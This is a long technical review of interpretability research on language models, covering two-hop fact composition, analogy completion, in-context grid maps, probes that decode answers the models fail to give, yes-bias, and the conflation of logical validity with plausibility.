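Most of these models learned strings of symbols, with one token for each entity. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) instead used short English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, a home city, a friend, an enemy and other attributes, which allowed two-hop questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Some people appeared in two-hop training text, while others appeared only in their own biographies.

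Karmim and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on nine mixtures of text. In the best mixture, accuracy on new two-hop questions reached 76% for people who had appeared in two-hop text. For people who hadn't, it was 1% to 2% in every mixture. Forgotten facts can't explain the low accuracy, because in the best mixture the model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about this second group correctly. Training text that named the bridge entity didn't help by itself, even for people who appeared in it. To help, two-hop text had to leave the entity out, as the test questions did.

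*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, tested models that had already learned English and much else. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented marriages and birthplaces. The training data included two-hop questions for 450 chains of facts but only the single facts for another 243. All four models answered two-hop questions about those 243 chains no better than chance unless they could write out their reasoning.

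Balesni and colleagues tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order across the layers. They point out that if order were the only problem and models stored facts in random layers, models should answer about half of the questions correctly by luck. They trained the lower layers of Llama on the first facts and higher layers on the second facts, but the model remained close to chance. Training in stages also harmed recall of the single facts, which weakens the test. And the higher layers still learned each second fact from questions that named its subject in the text, so they were not trained to take the subject from an earlier lookup. Zhang and colleagues' first repair provided that training.

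In another attempt, an extra training objective rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for questions about new people, so the attempt couldn't show what would happen if it did represent the bridge entity for those questions.

Llama could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine one invented fact with one it already knew. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 such sets of facts, Llama recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real fact about 65% of the time, and it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both.

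Balesni and colleagues found this last result surprising and left it unexplained. But it fits the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' table, because the new fact comes first and the familiar fact second. Ordinary text probably trained Llama to retrieve facts about Scala from indirect descriptions. This is a guess, since nobody has checked Llama's training text.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because a model learns one representation of the bridge entity as the output of the first fact and another as the input of the second, and the two don't match. Fu and colleagues later found such a mismatch in their small model. A lack of "b to b" examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation in large models. Lin and colleagues note that pretraining already teaches models to repeat a given word, but the fine-tuned models still failed.

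### How far small models stand in for large ones

The small models differ from commercial ones in ways that could matter. They learn random facts with no related knowledge, and they are trained on the same facts repeatedly. They also get far more practice at combining facts than ordinary text is likely to provide. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions for each practised fact, and they cite a ratio of about 0.5 for a standard Wikipedia-based question set.

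The looped model was also tested on real facts in English, taken from a densely connected part of the Wikidata database. It scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. Looping therefore doesn't depend on artificial symbols, but the facts were selected to keep the same high ratio of practice.

Model size has made little difference in these experiments. Wang and colleagues found that larger models learned faster but still couldn't combine isolated facts, and Karmim and colleagues found the same failure in models with 124 million to 774 million weights. These models are still much smaller than GPT-4o, which could usually combine two known facts when a country linked them but rarely when a year did. GPT-4o might have had more practice with countries, because text probably refers to a country indirectly and then says something about it much more often than it does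 with a year. If so, we can use small models to learn how a large model can fail, but not to estimate how often it does.

General training can also be slow to teach models to combine facts, even when the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, several model designs that mix attention with other mechanisms all failed to do two-hop reasoning reliably.

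In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation drawn from a small model also applied to large ones, using facts given in the prompt. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights could follow a two-step chain on its own, but they guessed between the possible answers when the prompt also contained an unrelated chain. A three-layer model went through a similar guessing phase early in training, then abruptly learned to look up the bridge entity in one layer and the answer in the next. Guo and colleagues predicted that large models fine-tuned with one distracting chain would learn the same procedure and therefore handle several distracting chains, and their experiments supported this.

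A similar test could distinguish between the storage and form explanations in a pretrained model. When the model fails an "Imagine" question, researchers could take a form of "John Lennon" that it normally receives as input and mix it into the hidden state at "Imagine" in a middle layer. If the model then answered "Yoko Ono", the later layers must have stored the marriage but been unable to use the original form of Lennon. If the answer stayed wrong, those layers might not store the marriage.

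## Do models apply relations and structures they have picked up from a prompt?

Detkov and colleagues found that models followed two-step chains perfectly when the prompt stated each fact. But a prompt often implies a relation or structure without stating it. The model then has to infer it before applying it, and can fail at either step.

### Completing an analogy

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested three old open-weight models (Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". To answer "George Orwell", a model must infer the relation "author of" from the first pair and apply it to *1984*.

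The researchers generated 50,000 analogies from a database of related entities and filtered them separately for each model. They first removed analogies that relied on facts the model didn't know, so they kept the example above only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". They then removed questions the model could answer without the analogy. They dropped the example if the model still answered "George Orwell" when the prompt was only "1984 is to", or when Austen's name was missing from the first pair.

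On the remaining analogies, Qwen was wrong 43% of the time, Llama 53% and Gemma 57%. Missing facts can't explain these errors. A missing relation can't explain them either, because the models applied "author of" correctly when the prompt named it.

Lee and colleagues first used attention knockout to find where the relation gets lost. Blocking the final token's attention to "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking its attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers had a larger one. The model therefore seems to gather what it needs from the first pair at the position of "Jane Austen". They then used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at these positions. Facts about the entities were about as easy to read when the model failed as when it succeeded, but the relation was readable much less often when it failed.

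That difference suggests that the relation often fails to form, but the method could have detected the relation even where it had not formed. To read the relation at "Jane Austen", the researchers inserted the hidden state for that name into a prompt that also contained "Persuasion", so the model could have worked out "author of" from the two names. Because the model had the same help on right and wrong answers, the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

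### Repairing failed analogies in two steps

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the errors. First, they replaced the opening pair with one that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had completed correctly. For example, "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" might become "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle". If the model then answered correctly, the original pair had probably failed to convey the relation.

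When the model still failed, the researchers copied the hidden state at the second name, now Doyle's, onto the word "as", which links the two pairs. They chose "as" because cutting the connection to it often changed the output on failed questions.

| Model | Errors repaired by a new first pair | Remaining errors repaired by the patch | Errors repaired in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
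| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The patch percentages apply only to errors that survived the first repair. For Gemma, that was 61.6% of the errors, so the total is:

38.4% + 0.381 × 61.6% = 38.4% + 23.5% = 61.9%

If a new first pair fixes an error, the error fits "not formed", because the model had learned the relation but the original pair didn't elicit it. Errors that only the patch fixes fit "not used", because the information was present at the second name but didn't get any further without the patch. On this reading, Gemma failed to form the relation in about 38% of its errors and failed to use it in about 23%, and neither repair fixed the remaining 38%. Lee and colleagues contrast this with research on people, who mainly have trouble finding the relation and can usually apply it once they have it.

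These percentages are rough. A new pair could also help by strengthening a relation that had formed weakly, which would move some errors from "not formed" to "not used". Besides "author of", Doyle's hidden state represents a British writer, and that alone might push the model towards naming another one. Copying in the state of a writer from an unrelated sentence would have tested this, but the study doesn't report such a control.

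The patch results also come from the best of hundreds of layer combinations, and that choice was not checked on separate questions. This is still stricter than the count Biran and colleagues used, because the same combination was used for all of a model's questions. The repairs covered only three relations: "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

Other evidence suggests that models can apply a relation once it reaches the right layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested this by copying the final token's state between prompts that name the relation outright. Copying the state from a prompt about the language of France into one about its capital could make the model answer "French". The researchers also copied a state from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about France's capital. An answer of "Japanese" would mean that the copied state contained a finished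 answer, and "French" would mean that the model had applied the copied relation to the country in its own prompt. In every model, the relation could be transferred several layers earlier than the entity. So models can apply a relation to a new entity, at least when the relation is familiar, and failed analogies may have more to do with getting the relation to the layers that apply it.

### Matching one structure to another

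Some analogies depend on a whole set of relations. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on two groups of invented entities with the same pattern of relations. The models saw some of the matching pairs and had to work out the rest. They first memorised the training data, then learned to combine two facts, and later learned to match entities across the groups.

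By then, the two groups had similar layouts in the models' internal space, and a model could get from an entity to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector each time. The models needed both the matching layout and the vector to succeed. When the training data contained only 100 kinds of relation, the ability never appeared, which would be a case of "not learned". The models probably failed because entities with so few distinguishing relations are hard to match.

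Lee and colleagues looked for a similar correspondence in short stories. Their models had to choose which of two stories was analogous to an original story, and the wrong option shared more nouns with the original. For each pair of stories, the researchers counted the tokens that were each other's closest match, such as "house" in one story and "lungs" in the other. When Qwen chose correctly, the original had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the wrong one, but when it chose incorrectly, the wrong story had at least as many in most layers. The researchers didn't intervene on these matches, so we can't tell whether poor matching caused the wrong choices.

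### Building a map from a list of words

A prompt can also imply an arrangement that no model could have learned in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk, a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before it on the grid, and measured whether the model predicted a neighbour of the last word. After enough words, the hidden states of neighbouring words had moved so close together that a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states resembled the grid. This is known as in-context representation learning.

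Lepori and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and OLMo 2 13B can use such a map. They used 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

They used two measures of how well the hidden states fit the arrangement. Both start by averaging each word's hidden state over its recent occurrences. The first, normalised Dirichlet energy, compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all words:

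energy = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the averaged hidden state of word i, and lower energy means that neighbours' hidden states are closer together. The second measure, distance correlation, takes every pair of words and correlates the distance between their hidden states with the number of steps between them on the grid or line. It is 1 when the two are exactly proportional.

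Suppose three words lie on a line in the order apple, car, bird, and each hidden state is a single number. If the states are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33 and the distance correlation is 1. If they are 0, 2 and 1, the energy rises to (4 + 1) / 6 = 0.83 and the correlation falls to −0.5.

Lepori and colleagues generally found that energy fell and correlation rose as the list got longer, although a few maps formed and then deteriorated.

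### Delaying the prediction

In their first test, Lepori and colleagues varied when the model had to continue the list. In one version, the list was part of the model's reply, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the list was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. They ran 1,000 random arrangements of the words for each combination of model and layout.

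The models were reliable in the immediate version but struggled in the delayed one. By both measures, the map was about as good in the delayed version as in the immediate one, and if anything slightly better. Longer lists didn't help. A decodable map was therefore not enough for the models to make valid predictions, even after a short delay.

It is less clear that the map caused the success in the immediate version. Park and colleagues thought it did, because energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) that repeats earlier sequences. If "bird" has followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. In a random walk, this always gives a valid next word without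 a map.

Switching off the 32 heads that did the most copying of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 40%. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid was still visible with the copying heads off, so the map alone was not enough to keep the predictions accurate.

The grid could be a side effect of a different set of heads, which copy information from each word to the next. The previous word in a walk is always a neighbour, so each word's average hidden state mixes that word with its neighbours. In a simulation, mixing random vectors once in this way was enough to make them form a grid. If this is the whole explanation, the model has only traces of which words appeared together, and these form a map only when a researcher plots them.

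It is probably not the whole explanation. The post acknowledges that the heads that blend neighbouring words are active from the start, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. In a test reported in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each position on a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and certain pairs of words from adjacent positions never appeared in sequence. The model still favoured these unseen neighbours over words from positions farther away. Exact copying can't produce this result, but a looser form of copying that treats words with similar neighbours as interchangeable might.

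### Applying a rule to the map

Lepori and colleagues' second test was harder to pass by copying. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, each pairing a word with the word two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word.

All the open models did poorly. Their best grid scores, on the 4-by-4 grid, were about 40% for both this rule and an easier one-step version. Choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33% on the one-step rule.

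Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) show in a later study of the same task that guessing can do equally well on the two-step rule. A 4-by-4 grid contains only eight pairs of words two steps apart in a given direction, and no word belongs to more than one pair. Six examples use twelve words and the question uses another, which leaves three possible answers. A model that guesses among those three will be right a third of the time. The models' 40% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they used the map at all.

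The models might also have failed to work out the rule from the examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the 4-by-4 grid. These models could work out the rule and apply it when the prompt gave each word's position.

But stating the coordinates helps in two ways, much as writing "John Lennon" does in a two-hop question. It puts the positions in a form that attention can easily retrieve, and it supplies anything the model's own map lacked. Low Dirichlet energy shows only that neighbours are close together. A model must also represent which neighbour is below which, and it can't do that without general concepts such as "next" and "previous".

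### Does the map reach the examples?

Lepori and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the examples. The hidden states had higher Dirichlet energy in the examples, which means they reflected the grid less well there. They take this as further evidence that the map is inert.

The same result also supports a different explanation. The model formed a map of the grid during the walk, but when it later reads "city" in an example, it may no longer have much information at that token about where "city" is on the grid. This would count as "not used" over the whole prompt, since a map exists and has no effect on the answer, but as "not formed" at the tokens where the model has to work out the rule.

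Higher energy in the examples isn't conclusive, because attention could still look up each word's position in the walk. Copying the words' hidden states from the walk into the examples would be a more direct test. If accuracy rose, the map was good enough but hadn't been available where the model needed it. If accuracy stayed low, either the map was too crude or the later layers couldn't use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest making the map available to earlier layers, as back-patching does for bridge entities, but they didn't try it.

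### Results from leading models

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could write out their reasoning before answering. Some did moderately well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

The two Gemini models scored nearly 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could apply the rule. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, although the grading didn't check whether they placed the words correctly. The leading models scored higher when told the size of the grid and the kind of rule to expect, but still didn't reach 100%.

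Newer models have superseded all four. In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues published *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, which tests the two-step rule on several kinds of grid. Before the question, they added up to 32 worked demonstrations, each with its own arrangement of words, a walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer. Given 32 demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored over 80% with reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved.

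Unlike this test, the GPT-5 test used much longer walks and allowed written reasoning. Lepori and colleagues had tried giving open models worked demonstrations, without success, but they used at most three and kept every word in the same place. Even so, the new result shows that the collapse on grids was not a fixed limit of language models.

Some of the improvement comes from learning to rule out words already seen in the demonstrations, which does not require a map. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, three small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The closed models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the order of the words.

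### What the demonstrations change

Matsutani and colleagues examined the internal representations of the three Qwen3 models, which have 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The demonstrations didn't improve how the models represented the walk. A probe could recover which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and Dirichlet energy in the walk barely changed.

The demonstrations did make the words in the examples fit the grid better, and the final token gave relatively more of its attention to the walk. This supports the idea that the map normally fades before the model reaches the examples. The map also moved to different directions in the hidden states, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations couldn't read the map in prompts without them. Fu and colleagues' experiments on bridge entities showed that the form of a representation can determine whether later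 layers can use it. Something similar could be happening here, but nobody has tested whether the map's move is why the answers improve.

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models used the map by erasing the directions that encoded it and comparing the damage with that from erasing the same number of random directions. They did this for three models on five kinds of grid. Without demonstrations, erasing the map did less damage than erasing random directions in 14 of the 15 combinations. With 16 demonstrations, it did more damage in 9 of them. They conclude that demonstrations increase the models' use of the map, but only partially.

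Their detailed results weaken this conclusion. With demonstrations, erasing random directions did less damage in all 15 combinations, while erasing the map did more damage in 8 and less in 7. Much of the change in the comparison therefore came from the random directions. The effects were also small. For the smallest model on the 4-by-4 grid, erasing the map cut the probability of the right answer by about a tenth, with or without demonstrations. These small models may use the map a little, but most of their improvement probably comes from elimination.

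### When the prompt states the relations

Models do much better with relations that a prompt spells out. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relations the prompts didn't state, such as whether Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Models with more than about 10 billion weights could usually answer, even when the names were random strings of letters.

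To test what the models had stored, the researchers then replaced the hidden states for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. Gemma 3 27B then treated Alice, not Daisy, as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. The model must therefore represent that place separately from the name of the person in it, which makes the representation an abstraction in the strict sense. It is also deployable, because the model's answers to later questions followed the change. The pattern held for age comparisons and other kinds of relation in every model that could do the task.

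Qin and colleagues found that models mostly store such relations as separate links between pairs, not as a single map of everyone, and combine the links when a question requires it. This may help to explain the poor results on grids. "Alice has daughter Beth" gives a link and its direction, so a model can follow two links in a row and reach the right person. A random walk on a grid gives only the links, so to find the word two places below "apple", a model first has to work out from many of them which ones run in the same direction.

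## Can a model encode the right answer and give the wrong one?

Models sometimes misreport a value that the prompt states outright. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small open models prompts that began with a line such as "KEY1 = [apple]", followed by filler text, "KEY2 = [banana]", more filler, and a request for the value of KEY1. The filler repeated the competing word, "banana", 12 times. A model needs no outside knowledge to answer "apple", so missing facts can't explain its errors.

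With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 20% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it gave a wrong word from a list of about 50 possible values. On those errors, a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the final token picked the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Other small models did better, including Gemma 2 2B, which was right 99.5% of the time in a similar test at the same length.

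### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues describe this gap with mutual information. I(V; X) measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about V. Let V be the correct word, H the hidden state at the final token and Y the word the model ranks highest among the candidates:

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

The model computes Y from H, and computation can't add information about V, so the used information is never more than the available information. The same is true of a probe's guess, f(H). It follows that:

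I(V; H) − I(V; Y) ≥ I(V; f(H)) − I(V; Y)

If the probe's guesses carry more information about the correct word than the model's answers do, the right-hand side is positive, and the model left at least that much information unused. An imperfect probe is enough to show this, because a better one would only reveal a larger gap.

Accuracy gives a minimum for each quantity. If M words are equally likely and the error rate is ε, Fano's inequality states:

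I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

Here h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε), and the result is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Identifying one of 50 words with certainty takes ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Qwen's highest-ranked candidate was right on 25.5% of trials, and the probe was right on 73.9% of the trials where Qwen chose a wrong word:

model: 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 ≈ 0.45 nats

probe: 3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 ≈ 2.32 nats

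The hidden state therefore seems to hold about five times as much information as the answer does. But the first figure covers all trials, while the second covers only errors. The formula also assumes that all correct words are equally common, which may not be true among the errors, so Karim and colleagues treat 2.32 as a rough guide.

Both figures are also minimums, and a proof would need an upper limit on the information in the answers. A model that always swapped "apple" and "banana" would never be right about either, but anyone who knew about the swap could work out the correct word from its answer. Nothing suggests that Qwen did this, but the minimums don't rule it out.

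Mutual information also includes information that takes a lot of computation to extract, such as the sum of two numbers that the model has encoded but not added. The main evidence that Qwen had retrieved "apple" is therefore that a simple probe could find it.

The probe's accuracy was 2% before the first layer, 8% at layer 18 and 74% at the last layer, so the correct word becomes readable from the final token's activations in the second half of the network. The model then scores another word higher, much as it scored the bridge entity above the correct answer in the two-hop questions that Yu and colleagues studied. In another run at this length, the most probable wrong word was on average about 2.8 times as probable as the correct one, so the correct word may often have been a close second.

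Why the model outputs the wrong word is less clear. Karim and colleagues copied the outputs of individual attention and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) steps from prompts with random filler into prompts with the repeated competitor. Copying from some late attention steps helped, and they conclude that late MLP steps corrupt the answer. But copying the last MLP step's output made the answer worse in Qwen and Gemma. If that step were causing the errors, replacing its output with one from an easier prompt should have helped.

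### Stating the value again

Karim and colleagues also tried restating the correct value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

This repair is consistent with more than one diagnosis. The probe result comes from prompts with a filler length of 256, and the probe's accuracy had already fallen to 39% at 512. There is no probe result for 1,024, where "apple" may never have reached the final token. If it didn't, restating the word helped by giving attention a nearer copy to retrieve. Karim and colleagues also describe restating as a way to increase the available information.

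Restating the value also makes it appear more often, which could offset the repetitions of "banana" without changing how the model retrieves anything. Stating an irrelevant or wrong value instead would help test this. Karim and colleagues built both controls into their software but did not report the results.

At 256 tokens, where the probe could often read the value, restating it raised accuracy from 20% to 97%. This is better evidence of a problem with use, because the final state often already contained the value the model failed to give. Restating the value helped less on a more natural task about notes, where it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43% to 60% at the longest distance.

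### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a similar gap on a task that requires some reasoning. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark about cause and effect. The evidence in each prompt contradicts common sense. One question, for example, describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

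The models' Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Probes trained on questions that agree with common sense were right at least 96.9% of the time on questions that contradict it. The probe for the largest Qwen model had a perfect score, but the model answered only half of the questions correctly.

Ding and Zhang sort the possible outcomes into a grid:

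| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer is readable in the hidden state** | Encoded and expressed | Encoded but not expressed ("causal tongue-tie") |
| **Right answer is not readable** | Right for some other reason ("causal parrot") | No internal signal |

An ordinary benchmark score shows only whether an answer is right or wrong. "Causal tongue-tie", in which the model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one, corresponds to "not used". An error with no internal signal of the right answer could be either "not learned" or "not formed".

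The evidence counts against some simple explanations for the probes' success. Probes trained on random labels scored only 64% to 69%. Probes trained on the real labels also did well at two layers that Ding and Zhang chose in advance. The logit lens, applied to earlier layers, gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the probes weren't just decoding an answer that the model was already about to give.

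### What the probe was reading

The probe may have been detecting the wording of the question rather than its answer, though. Ding and Zhang paired each question with its reversal, such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and "Does lung cancer cause smoking?". A probe could tell these apart by which event the question names as the cause, without any information about what smoking causes in the story. They acknowledge that their labels partly overlap with the format of the question.

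The same problem affects another of their results. Qwen2.5-7B answered the ordinary causal question correctly 26.3% of the time, but it was right 98.8% of the time when choosing between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse. In a story where smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, so the model could choose correctly while ignoring the part that contradicts common sense.

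Ding and Zhang support their reading of the probe with a stricter test. They wrote six kinds of story, 24 of each, that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model itself were both right every time. This is good evidence that the model can encode causal structure, but it doesn't show a model encoding the structure and then answering wrongly.

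The probe's direction also depends on wording. When Ding and Zhang trained a probe on one phrasing of the commonsense-defying questions and tested it on four others, its accuracy averaged 67.2% and was at chance for some combinations. Either this probe found something narrower than an abstraction, or it missed what the phrasings have in common.

### Erasing, pushing and copying the signal

Ding and Zhang next tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the direction that separates a question from its reversal. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed between the original and reversed versions of 30 commonsense questions. Erasing the direction in the last layer reduced this difference by 96.3%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

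This is weaker evidence than it looks. The direction was calculated from the differences between such pairs, so erasing it was bound to make the hidden states in each pair more alike. In the last layer, similar states produce similar answers. A method designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to read the label reduced the difference between the outputs by only 21.6%. Much of the larger effect may therefore come from other information along the same direction. The test also measured how far the two outputs differed, not whether either was right.

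Pushing the hidden state along the direction did not correct the answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. However, with 80 questions, the test could have missed a change of up to about 10 points.

Copying the whole hidden state seemed to work better. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly and replaced the last layer's state at the final token with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, while copying the state from a random question corrected 13.

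But after the last layer, the model only converts the state into token scores, so if the patch replaces that layer's output, the model must give the answer to the other question. With only "Yes" and "No" as options, that answer will often be right by luck. The 24 corrections are a rate of 57%, with a confidence interval of 43% to 71%, which includes the 50% we would expect if the correct answers to the two questions were unrelated. The lower rate for random questions could be due to a different mix of "Yes" and "No" answers.

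A better test would copy activations only from questions with the opposite correct answer. A patch that merely transfers an answer would then correct no errors. Patching an earlier layer would also leave the model more layers to apply a causal relation to the story in its own prompt.

### A bias towards "yes"

A bias toward answering "Yes" may be a simpler explanation for the low scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek 7B answered "Yes" to all 80 of Ding and Zhang's questions, and two other models did so more than 90% of the time. A model that always answers "Yes" scores 47.5% on this test, whatever its hidden states contain.

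*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined such a bias in Qwen3 models. The models had to judge whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half of the conclusions did. The model with 0.6 billion weights answered "YES" every time.

The researchers compared a probe with the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO". They subtracted the "NO" score from the "YES" score and measured how well the difference ranked the conclusions, using AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

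| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model must choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the model's own scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Even the smallest model usually favoured "YES" more strongly when the conclusion was valid than when it was invalid. But it always answered "YES" because "YES" always scored higher than "NO". Requiring a larger lead over "NO" before counting the answer as "YES" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by bringing the two scores closer together.

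Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three cases:

- If the model's own scores rank the conclusions well, the verdict has reached the output and the threshold is wrong.
- If only the probe ranks them well, the output doesn't express the verdict.
- If neither does, there is no readable verdict to recover.

They found the last case when the smallest model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid. The probe's AUC on that task was only 0.58.

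If a model encodes the right verdict but answers wrongly because its threshold is off, the verdict still counts as "not used". But we can correct the threshold by changing one number, without access to hidden states. Ding and Zhang don't report how well their models' own scores ranked the questions, so we can't tell how much of their gap a different threshold would close.

Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar bias on Jiang and Zhai's problems about people in a line. With up to 32 names, it answered "yes" almost every time, although probes could decode the correct answer almost perfectly. The bias towards "yes" was about two and a half times as strong as the signal from the individual question. On larger problems, the correct answer became harder to decode, so the bias does not fully explain the errors there.

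Newer closed models can show a related inconsistency in their text. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a test in which new evidence should change the answer from "yes" to "no", but GPT-5.1 made the change only 3.5% of the time. Some models in the study correctly labelled the effect of the evidence, then gave an answer that contradicted the label in the same reply. Without access to the models' hidden states, nobody can tell whether a wrong threshold or something else caused this inconsistency.

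### Validity and plausibility

Probes for logical validity can also pick up on plausibility, because conclusions that follow from their premises often sound more plausible than those that don't. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the smallest model still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, down from 0.962 with them. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones in different roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model therefore encoded something about validity, but much of the probe's overall success came from plausibility.

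Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied how validity and plausibility interfere with each other. They gave ten Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, arguments such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." This argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. Other arguments were invalid but had true conclusions.

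Their measure of bias, the content effect, can be written as:

content effect = accuracy when validity and plausibility agree − accuracy when they conflict

Qwen2.5-32B was right 99.0% of the time when they agreed and 64.2% when they conflicted, a content effect of 0.348.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for validity by subtracting the average hidden state before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the models' judgements of whether the conclusions were true. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity of these directions was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the late layers. The similarity between validity and two unrelated concepts was close to zero. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering along the plausibility direction could reverse most verdicts about validity.

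The directions might overlap partly because late layers prepare the next token, and the answers "valid" and "true" have similar meanings. Neither comparison task used an answer that close to "valid". Asking for arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" would help separate the concepts from the words.

Overlap alone also doesn't determine how biased a model is. Models with more overlap tended to have a larger content effect, but written reasoning sharply reduced the effect without significantly reducing the overlap.

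Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate validity from plausibility by steering the model. They subtracted the average state during plausibility judgements from the average state during validity judgements, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged validity. The table shows the accuracy that their published scores imply.

| Model | Validity and plausibility agree | They conflict | Overall |
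|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.0% → 85.8% | 64.2% → 78.6% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2% → 98.9% | 75.9% → 94.6% | 86.5% → 96.7% |

Steering Qwen2.5-32B removed errors on conflicting arguments but added almost as many on the others. The bias nearly disappeared, but the model became hardly any better at logic. Qwen3-14B improved much more. However, its steered score of 96.7% is the same as the paper's score for that model with written reasoning, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

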